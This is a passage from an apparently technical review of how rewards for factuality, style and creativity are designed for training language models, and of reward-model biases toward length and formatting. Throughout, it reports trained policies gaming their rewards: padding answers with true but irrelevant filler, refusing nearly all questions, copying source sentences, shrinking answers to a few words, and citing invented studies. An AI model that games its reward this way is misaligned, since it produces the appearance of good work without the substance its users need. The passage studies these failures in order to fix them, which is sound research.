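That example comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, who responded with a reward that has three terms:

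$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which discourages very short answers because one true claim scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the answer $y$ to the original model's answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$. This is meant to discourage irrelevant answers.

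The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of these terms. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
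| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The policy trained on precision and detail scored highest on factuality but gave the worst answers. It had learned to include general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, and the team chose this version as its main model.

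However, the relevance term is rather small. With $\mu = 0.1$ and no detail term, the original garden designer answer gets 6/9 + 0.1 = 0.77 if the judge prefers it, while the padded one gets 18/21 = 0.86 even if the judge rejects it. The term probably worked in training because answers to the same prompt usually differ less in precision than these two do.

A reward can also measure recall, which is how many of the facts that belong in an answer appear in it. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each prompt from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important ones that were supported. The recall reward depends on how much of the checklist an answer covers. Claims outside the checklist earn no recall reward, but a small truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer.

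On one benchmark, training a 14-billion-parameter policy on the truthfulness score alone raised precision from 0.44 to 0.72 but cut recall from 0.66 to 0.37. The checklist alone left both almost unchanged. Using both raised precision to 0.55 and recall to 0.68. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could produce, so this method helps a policy use those facts but doesn't reward it for learning new ones.

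*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed penalty $\epsilon$ for every claim, so a true claim scores $1 - \epsilon$ and a false one scores $-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, a claim raises the expected score only when it is more likely than not to be true. That discourages guessing, but the 12 statements about gardening would still score 6 points.

### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards

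A simpler way to discourage padding is to give no credit for individual claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a language model found no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding a true claim to an answer with no errors doesn't raise its reward, and attempting to add one risks introducing an error that reduces the reward to 0.

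They compared this binary reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The first two rows are error rates, so lower is better.

| Measure | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong short answers (%) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval, general answer quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

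The two rewards reduced errors in long answers by similar amounts, but only the VeriScore reward made general answers much worse. With the binary reward, the policy mostly dropped wrong claims from its biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The comparison may not be quite fair. The team's rule was to stop training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, yet the VeriScore policy lost 23% on AlpacaEval. If they applied the rule only to the binary reward, some of its advantage comes from the stopping rule.

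An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being correct, an answer with eight claims is free of errors 66% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the policy learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and the team had to strengthen the penalty to prevent this. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every answer contains an error, because all of them score 0.

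*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later trained four models with both kinds of reward. The table shows average $F_1@K$ on five benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

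The results here varied a lot between models but were almost the same for the two rewards. The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Dropping more than half the claims in a biography while keeping nearly all the correct ones should raise $F_1@K$ considerably, but Luo and colleagues measured a rise from only 39.90 to 40.05 on biographies with the binary reward. They used different training prompts, so the benefit of these rewards seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

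Their own method did better without a factuality reward. They trained the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps, which raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.11.

### An independent comparison of five methods

Most of these results come from the people who designed the rewards. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods in October 2026:

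- **FLAME** applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by factual precision.
- **FactAlign** trains on whole answers and single sentences labelled as desirable or undesirable, using a form of $F_1@K$ for the whole answers.
- **KnowRL** uses GRPO with rewards for format, a correct answer and supported facts in the reasoning.
- **FactGRPO** is the study's name for Meta's method with the three-term reward.
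- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds the estimate to the prompt, and trains with PPO on a reward that depends on it.

The team first repeated each experiment in its original setup and could not fully reproduce any method's results. FLAME made biographies more factual than ordinary training did, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, and its answers won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, against a published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points above its starting point, but the version the team retrained without part of the training data scored 2.6 points below it. FAITH gained 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 in the original paper.

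On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, KnowRL's released model gave two correct answers, down from nine before training. The result appeared to reproduce very well because accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this metric excludes questions that the model declines to answer, and the trained model declined 93% of the 500.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models under the same conditions. They used VeriScore to score long answers, which were 495 biographies and 253 responses to general fact-seeking prompts, called Alpaca-Fact. For short answers, they used SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o as the judge. A language model separately marked which claims were relevant to the prompt. "Relevant precision" below is the score after removing irrelevant claims.

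| Method | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography, relevant precision | Alpaca-Fact precision | Alpaca-Fact, relevant precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 0.416 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 | 0.435 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 | 0.403 |
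| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 | 0.231 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.170 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's higher relevant precision on biographies, an artifact of answering in about three words. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in $F_1@K$ on biographies after relevance filtering, but it was not significant with a slightly larger $K$.

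This is strong evidence that the published gains don't carry over easily to a new setup, but it is a weak test of Meta's reward. The team trained FactGRPO for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and updated only a small set of added weights. Its large loss on TruthfulQA came from the supervised training before reinforcement learning, which had already lowered accuracy to 0.236. Luo and colleagues found a gain of about 6 points for a VeriScore reward on the same Llama model, which suggests that longer training can help, though perhaps by less than the 23 points of precision that Meta reported.

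The study's analysis of the rewards depends less on the amount of training. FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims, which are true but irrelevant. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on the relevance term, which could have added at most 0.1 to the reward.

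Filler clearly raises the reward, but it didn't increase consistently over the short training run, so it is less clear that training taught the policy to add it. Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers. Removing them lowered biography precision by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost more, 15 points to the untrained model's 13.

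The other rewards had different faults. FAITH's reward model accepts any answer that the reference answer contains, so fragments can pass. Its supervised training data also consists of very short answers, and average biography length fell from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began. KnowRL looks up evidence by Wikipedia page title, which ordinary questions don't supply, so its factuality term gave no useful signal on open-ended prompts. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher per thousand words than FLAME's own. FactAlign's reward did score FactAlign's answers higher, but the benchmarks showed no matching improvement.

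### The value of "I don't know"

A reward for short answers also has to set a value for declining to answer, which determines how confident a policy should be before it attempts a question. Under KnowRL's reward, a policy with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$ if it answers and 1 if it declines, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 2/3.

| Reward | Correct | Declines | Wrong | Answering pays if |
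|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | −1 | −1 | $p > 0$ |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | $p > 1/2$ |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | $p > 2/3$ |
| Binary retrieval reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

SimpleQA is so hard for small models that $p$ is almost always below 2/3. In four of the KnowRL training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the policy ended up refusing 97 to 100% of questions. The runs that avoided this used a lower learning rate and started with supervised training, so their policies probably changed too little to exploit the reward fully. The binary retrieval reward also never favours answering over declining, and it relies on the penalty for drifting from the original model to preserve correct answers.

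*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the middle option by training Llama 3.1 8B on questions with retrieved documents. Averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% with TruthRL's reward, and correct ones rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. The accuracy-only reward produced more correct answers (52.2%) but also more wrong ones (47.7%). The better policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and developers can adjust the reward for wrong answers to reflect that harm.

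### Copying from the sources

When a prompt includes source documents, a policy has another shortcut. It can copy sentences from the documents, which almost certainly support them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, rewarding the share of sentences that the documents support. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The copied share of the model's text rose from 39% to 73%, and the share of expected answers that appeared in its text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

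Penalties mostly replaced one shortcut with another. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model kept copying at its old level but more than doubled refusals. A penalty on copying led the policy to decline to answer 64.5% of questions.

Pham and colleagues therefore changed which sentences earn a reward. Sentence $s$ earns

$$r_s = \mathbb{1}[\text{not copied}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{not implied by the question}] \cdot \phi(p_s), \qquad \phi(p) = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right)$$

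where $p_s$ is a checker's estimate of the probability that the documents support the sentence, and $\kappa$ is the threshold for counting it as supported. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, a sentence with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85 and one with 0.5 or less earns nothing. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers, so a copied sentence doesn't benefit from being in an otherwise good answer.

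Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the median error rate for sentences in the policy's own words fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences of this kind rose by 46%. The reward still does not test for relevance, so a true sentence about a side issue in the documents scores as high as one that answers the question.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also scores individual sentences, but it scores those in the model's reasoning. The model receives a reward for a correct final answer, plus a reward for each reasoning step that the evidence supports.

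### Missing evidence and disputed claims

All these rewards depend on finding the right evidence. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported, so a true but obscure claim scores no higher than a false one. Training on this reward can therefore push a policy toward well-documented subjects.

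The binary reward counts only contradictions. This avoids penalising obscure facts, but an invented detail also goes unpenalised if no retrieved page mentions the matter.

The source used to check claims can matter more than the training method. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

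The checker also makes mistakes when it has the evidence. Two of the study's authors labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. *FARCA* (2026) treats such errors as a central obstacle to training on factuality and gives less weight to unreliable verdicts.

Disputed claims are harder to handle because better retrieval doesn't settle them. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether a source supports a claim, that sources don't conflict, and that all claims matter equally. The first two assumptions hold fairly well for birth dates but not for a historian's view of why an empire fell. In that case, a reward based on the top search results would favour whichever view appears there most often. The third assumption is also risky, because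 an answer with 19 correct claims about a medicine and one wrong dose still has a precision of 0.95.

### The cost of checking during training

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the policy samples, so slow fact-checking can delay training. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences contains 23 claims. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check them, which takes roughly 100 seconds.

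Meta ran these steps in parallel and reduced the time to under 5 seconds per answer. This took 32 high-end processors for checking alone, as many as for updating the policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance and compared the whole answer with them in one step, which made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore. But the saved pages came from a search based on a reference answer, so they may not cover unusual claims.

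Li and colleagues avoided searches during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, their checklist and truthfulness model took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The drawback is that the truthfulness model has to score claims from what it learned beforehand, even as the policy's answers change.

### Answers that call for invention

Song and colleagues found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in stories. A story with no verifiable claims gets a VeriScore of 0, the same as a biography in which every claim is false. The binary reward would give most stories a score of 1, but it could reject a story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo, because that contradicts the history books.

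A developer could turn the accuracy score off for creative prompts, or use a gating network like ArmoRM's to give it very little weight. Neither works well for a historical story in which the battle's date should be right but a soldier who fought in it is invented. The scorer would have to determine which claims the reader is supposed to take as fact. VeriScore's extraction step partly does this by skipping fictional content, but a false date presented as history and a deliberate change to history can look the same in the text.

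## Scoring style

Developers may want a reward model to score style itself, such as the formal language of a court judgment. Style can also distort a score meant for something else, as when a reward model gives a false answer a higher score because it is longer and has headings. Developers who want to score accuracy therefore have to keep style from affecting the result.

### Distance from a reference corpus

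LexReward, the legal-text system with a reward model for each dimension, bases its Style labels on a formula that measures how much a text differs from real Chinese court judgments. Cai and colleagues took reference statistics from 1,000 judgments and chose five features that a program can compute.

| Feature | What the program compares with real judgments | Scale $s_k$ |
|---|---|---:|
| Word specificity | How often each legal term appears | 12.31 |
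| Subjective word control | How often each sentiment word appears | 12.70 |
| Sentence cohesion | Share of words that are conjunctions | 0.0116 |
| Sentence structure | Mean and spread of sentence length | 26.06 |
| Collocation correctness | Share of three- to six-word sequences that real judgments also use | 0.282 |

Sentence structure is the easiest to work through. Sentences in the reference judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. If an answer's sentences have mean length $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its distance from the reference is

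$$d = \sqrt{(\mu - 64.7)^2 + (\sigma - 45.3)^2}$$

An answer with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 25 has a distance of about 32.0, while one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 40 has a distance of 7.1.

The five distances have very different sizes, so the formula divides each one by $s_k$, its average over texts from 986 real judgments. The two answers above then get 1.23 and 0.27 for sentence structure. The reward is the mean of the five scaled distances, with a minus sign so that closer texts score higher:

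$$R_{\text{Style}}(y) = -\frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{d_k(y)}{s_k}$$

Because of this scaling, the real judgments average −1. A text scores 0 only if it matches all the reference statistics exactly, which real judgments rarely do. A policy can therefore outscore real judgments by writing more typical text.

For legal terms and sentiment words, the distance is the KL divergence, which measures how badly one set of frequencies matches another:

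$$d(y) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q_y(t)}$$

For a legal term $t$, $P(t)$ is its share of all legal terms in the reference judgments, and $Q_y(t)$ is its share of those in the answer. If a term is missing from the answer, the program gives it a tiny share, because a share of zero would make the distance infinite. Leaving out a term with a 1% share in the reference judgments adds roughly 0.2 to the distance, while using it half as often as usual adds only 0.007. The word specificity score therefore depends mostly on how many common legal terms appear at all. This favours long answers, and an answer about one narrow issue loses points for omitting terms that are irrelevant to that issue.

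The formula also doesn't use the prompt. Shuffling an answer's sentences would barely change any of the five features, even though it would make the argument hard to follow.

Despite these gaps, the formula picked the authentic text in 79% of pairs in the Style test. The two word features alone reached 76.5% and the three sentence features alone 77.5%, so the two groups seem to provide much of the same information.

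General-purpose reward models gave mixed results on this test. Skywork's model built on Qwen3 nearly matched the formula, but its counterpart built on Llama 3.1 scored only 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Qwen3 was probably trained on more Chinese legal text. Developers should therefore test a general reward model on a specialised style before using it to score that style.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

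Unlike court judgments, short stories don't share a standard style, so a style score for a story has to reflect whether a new passage suits the text around it. An LLM judge can assess this by reading both, but researchers at Meta found that LLM judges can get this kind of assessment badly wrong.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section from published computer-science papers, such as the abstract or the introduction, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged which version was better. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge instead used rubrics that a language model had written for each paper, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

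These rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised human-written sections for leaving details to other sections. A policy trained with such a judge would learn to write more sections that summarise the whole paper.

Li and colleagues corrected this by changing the instructions for writing rubrics. A language model writes rubrics from the current instructions, and a judge uses them to score the expert's section and the machine's. Another language model then looks at the scores and the cases the machine won, and revises the instructions to increase the expert's lead. This cycle repeats several times. On five papers kept out of this process, the experts initially trailed by 4.2 points, but by the fifth revision they led by 2.76. The revised rubrics reward sections that stay within their purpose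 and select details carefully.

Rubrics chosen this way could be detecting machine-written text rather than good writing, but one result suggests that they measure at least some real quality. Human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers, 0.95 on average ones and 0.37 on poorly written ones. If the rubrics only detected machine text, the lead would have been about the same in all three groups.

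The team then trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using the rubric scores as the reward. They call the method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on a scale where the human experts get 10. Li and colleagues then wrote a second set of rubrics aimed at the trained model's remaining faults. On these, the trained model scored only 7.0, while the original model scored 10.4. Training had therefore made the model worse in ways that the first rubrics did not capture.

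A second round of training used both sets, and the team kept a third set for testing. The final policy's lowest score across the three sets was 9.6, up from 8.1 for the original model and slightly ahead of 9.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But rubrics aimed at one policy's faults may be a poor measure of other writers. On the second set, eight of the ten language models in the comparison scored higher than the human experts, and GPT-5.6 scored 11.5.

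Scores depend on the judge as well as the rubric. With the original Qwen3.5-27B as judge, machine-written stories and encyclopedia sections scored higher than human ones even under the revised rubrics. Training helped much less with Wikipedia sections, where the policy's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge they used during training.

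Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September 2026, claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem" (slop is a common name for poor machine-written prose). As Novaknown points out in *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the human evidence came from 38 judgments. The researchers made these themselves, without knowing which model had written which text. They preferred the trained policy to the original model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories.

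Those margins are too large to be chance, so the training produced writing that the researchers liked better. But they didn't report a human comparison with the experts' originals or with stronger language models, so the only evidence that the policy comes close to expert writing is its scores on the team's own rubrics.

### Counting features that a judge misses

The story experiment also shows that a learned style score can miss differences between a model's prose and human writing. The policy had to continue a published story from the middle of a scene, matching the story's voice, point of view and tone. Training with the learned rubrics raised the policy's score from 2.8 to 8.2, but some measurable features of its prose moved further from those of human authors.

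Li and colleagues tried to correct this by multiplying the rubric reward by a second score. A program computed that score by comparing each continuation with the human author's on features such as sentence length and punctuation.

| Measure | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward only | Rubric and feature rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Mean sentence length | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
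| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Overall similarity of features | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

With the rubric reward alone, sentences doubled in length and became far longer than the human authors'. Adding the feature reward brought sentence length, paragraphs and semicolons much closer to those in the human writing without lowering the rubric score. The feature reward resembles LexReward's formula, but each reference is a single passage instead of a corpus. That suits stories, whose styles differ, but it requires a human-written continuation for every training prompt.

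Counted features don't work well as the only target either. In *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, Kannike (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to avoid habits common in machine-written prose, such as em dashes and lists of three. A program scored each text by its weighted count of these habits per 1,000 words. The original model averaged 121, while human writing usually scores below 15.

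One intermediate version scored 9.9 but wrote opinion pieces without opinions, cited invented studies and kept joining sentences with ", which". Kannike fixed this by adding a filter that checks whether an answer does what the prompt asked, and the released version scored 12.5. This was one developer's experiment with 161 training answers, but the failure is to be expected from a score that doesn't measure content.

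### How style distorts scores for correctness

A reward model can also respond to style when it is supposed to judge whether an answer is right. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures this. Each prompt comes with a correct answer and an incorrect one, both mostly written by GPT-4o. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons at three levels of difficulty.

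| Style of the correct answer | Incorrect answer is short | Incorrect answer is detailed | Incorrect answer is detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy measures how well a reward model detects errors when both answers have the same style. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects the model's choices, since a model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

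The top reward model in 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, was right in 74.7% of normal comparisons. Its accuracy rose to 89.0% when the correct answer was more elaborate and fell to 46.6% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. In the latter case, it scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, so it usually chose the longer or better-formatted wrong answer in those subjects.

A factual error can have very little effect on a reward model's score. A version of URM, a reward model with heads for separate attributes, scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

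The preference data probably explains much of the bias toward longer answers. According to *Patterning in Practice*, the longer answer wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and reward models turn this moderate imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

The bias can also affect policies. Liu and colleagues compared four policies trained with different reward models. Those whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat depended less on length and formatting for their benchmark scores. Four policies are too few to establish how strong this relationship is, but the finding is consistent with the drift towards maximum length that OpenAI saw in its summaries.

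### Testing correctness and verbosity heads

Separate heads are one possible solution, since a verbosity head could score length while the correctness head scores only the content. Liu and colleagues tested this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer2 model. They plotted its correctness and verbosity scores for the short and detailed plain-text versions of each answer. If the heads worked as intended, correct answers would score higher on correctness at either length, and detailed answers would score higher on verbosity whether or not they were correct.

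The correctness scores separated right from wrong answers only on safety prompts, where the two are easy to tell apart. For instance, one answer might refuse to explain how to make a bomb while the other explains it. In mathematics and code, where the errors were subtler, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors. The overlap shows that the correctness head missed many errors, but it might have missed them even if every answer had been the same length. A more direct test would compare the correctness scores of short and detailed versions of the same answer. If the detailed version consistently scored higher, length would be affecting the correctness head.

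The benchmark results are more favourable to separate heads. Among the 20 reward models with the highest overall scores, Nemotron and two versions of URM ranked second to fourth in hard accuracy, with 51.5 to 56.1%. These models also differ from the others in size and training data, so their separate heads may not explain their ranking.

SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, had the highest hard accuracy, 69.4%, but an easy accuracy of only 57.5%, which suggests that it simply favoured plainer answers. High hard accuracy is therefore good evidence of resistance to style only if easy accuracy is also high.

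### Newer models and overcorrection

Reward models have improved a lot since then. The table compares the 2024 results with those of two models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), both built on Qwen3 and trained on a much larger and more carefully filtered set of preference pairs.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork 8B, 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
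| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 42 points in the older 8B model to 22 in the newer one. The version trained on 40 million pairs averages 96.0% across the three levels, so its hard accuracy must be at least 88%, since neither of the other two can exceed 100%. All of these Skywork models return a single score, so reducing the influence of style doesn't require separate heads.

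Some newer reward models make the opposite mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question, they prepared a correct solution and an incorrect one of about the same length, averaging 171 and 184 words. They also had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct solution had been expanded.

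An older model based on DeBERTa, a small text-analysis model, chose the correct solution about half the time when that solution was concise and much more often when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, sometimes choosing a short wrong one instead. Their developers had filtered the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

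### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of bias without retraining the reward models. Their method changes the features $h$ that a reward model's head uses to compute the score. The team averaged these features over the long correct solutions and over the concise correct ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

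$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

Both groups of solutions are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness. If the head is linear, with weights $w$, the reward changes from $r = w \cdot h$ to

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Here $p \cdot h$ works like a verbosity score for the answer, and $w \cdot p$ is how much each unit of verbosity adds to the reward. Suppose a long answer has a verbosity of 3 and a short one a verbosity of 1. If $w \cdot p$ is 0.4, the reward model favours longer answers, and the correction subtracts 1.2 from the long answer's reward and 0.4 from the short one's. If $w \cdot p$ is −0.4, the model penalises longer answers, and the correction adds the same amounts. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which bias the model has. This method resembles ArmoRM's verbosity correction.

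The correction reduced the gap between long and concise solutions with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, the average for the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models selected the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics question, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, perhaps because the 64 candidates varied less in length than the test solutions.

The same method reduced a bias against cautious wording. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The reward models therefore score an assertive tone higher, as Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers do.

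A reward model's preference for the writing style of particular language models may be harder to remove. Fein and colleagues measured how closely each answer resembled the typical output of ten language models, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They classify this preference as a complex bias that a single direction doesn't capture well.

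### Reweighting the training pairs

Developers can also try to remove style bias from the training data. *Patterning in Practice* tries this on a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B by reweighting the existing preference pairs, without adding or relabelling any. The method estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on easy, normal and hard RM-Bench comparisons. It then calculates weights intended to raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, and retrains the reward model with them.

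On RM-Bench, the simpler version raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%. A version that treated chat, code, mathematics and safety separately raised hard accuracy to 52.6% and lowered easy accuracy only to 82.0%. However, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, while the simpler version lowered it by 1.4. The method used RM-Bench to choose the weights and could have fitted them too closely to that benchmark, so the RewardBench 2 results are a useful check.

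Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1% with the simpler version and to 71.2% with the more detailed one. The reweighted models were therefore less affected by style but about as likely as before to miss an error when both answers looked alike. Skywork's newer 8B model improved on both counts, with normal accuracy 11 points higher than its 2024 predecessor's. However, it needed millions of additional preference pairs and was built on a newer language model.

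## Scoring creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. A program can estimate these qualities for a single text if it has something to compare the text with. Developers may also want variety across many texts. The quality branch of the Structural Reward Model checks each answer for repetition, which doesn't measure that variety.

### Novelty, surprise, value and variety

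*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta et al., 2025) turns these qualities into numbers that can influence training. It compares each answer with other good answers that people wrote to the same prompt.

| Quality | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Novelty | How far the answer's range of words differs from the usual range |
| Surprise | How improbable the answer is according to a language model |
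| Value | The score from an ordinary reward model |
| Diversity | Average distance in meaning from the other answers |

Novelty is the least intuitive of the four. If $D(y)$ is the average distance in meaning between the words of answer $y$, and $D(Y)$ is the same figure for the reference answers, then

$$\text{novelty}(y) = |D(y) - D(Y)|$$

If $D(Y)$ is 0.6, a wide-ranging story with a distance of 0.8 and a repetitive one with a distance of 0.4 both get a novelty of 0.2, while a story with an original plot but an ordinary range of words gets about 0. The surprise measure has a similar weakness, because typing errors and nonsense are also improbable. Neither measure is very informative without separate evidence that the text is good.

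*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) calls a task creative when editors, juries or voters, rather than fixed criteria, decide what a product is worth. By this definition, even coding is partly creative, since people decide which code to accept into a project. The definition suits reward models, which learn from such decisions, but it doesn't separate originality from other reasons for liking something.

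### Why comparisons are steadier than scores

Graders have no fixed standard for a poem that deserves 8 out of 10. A strict grader might give two poems 4 and 5, and a generous grader might give them 8 and 9, but both prefer the second poem. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this argument for pairwise comparison in *UniCreative*. They add that comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty.

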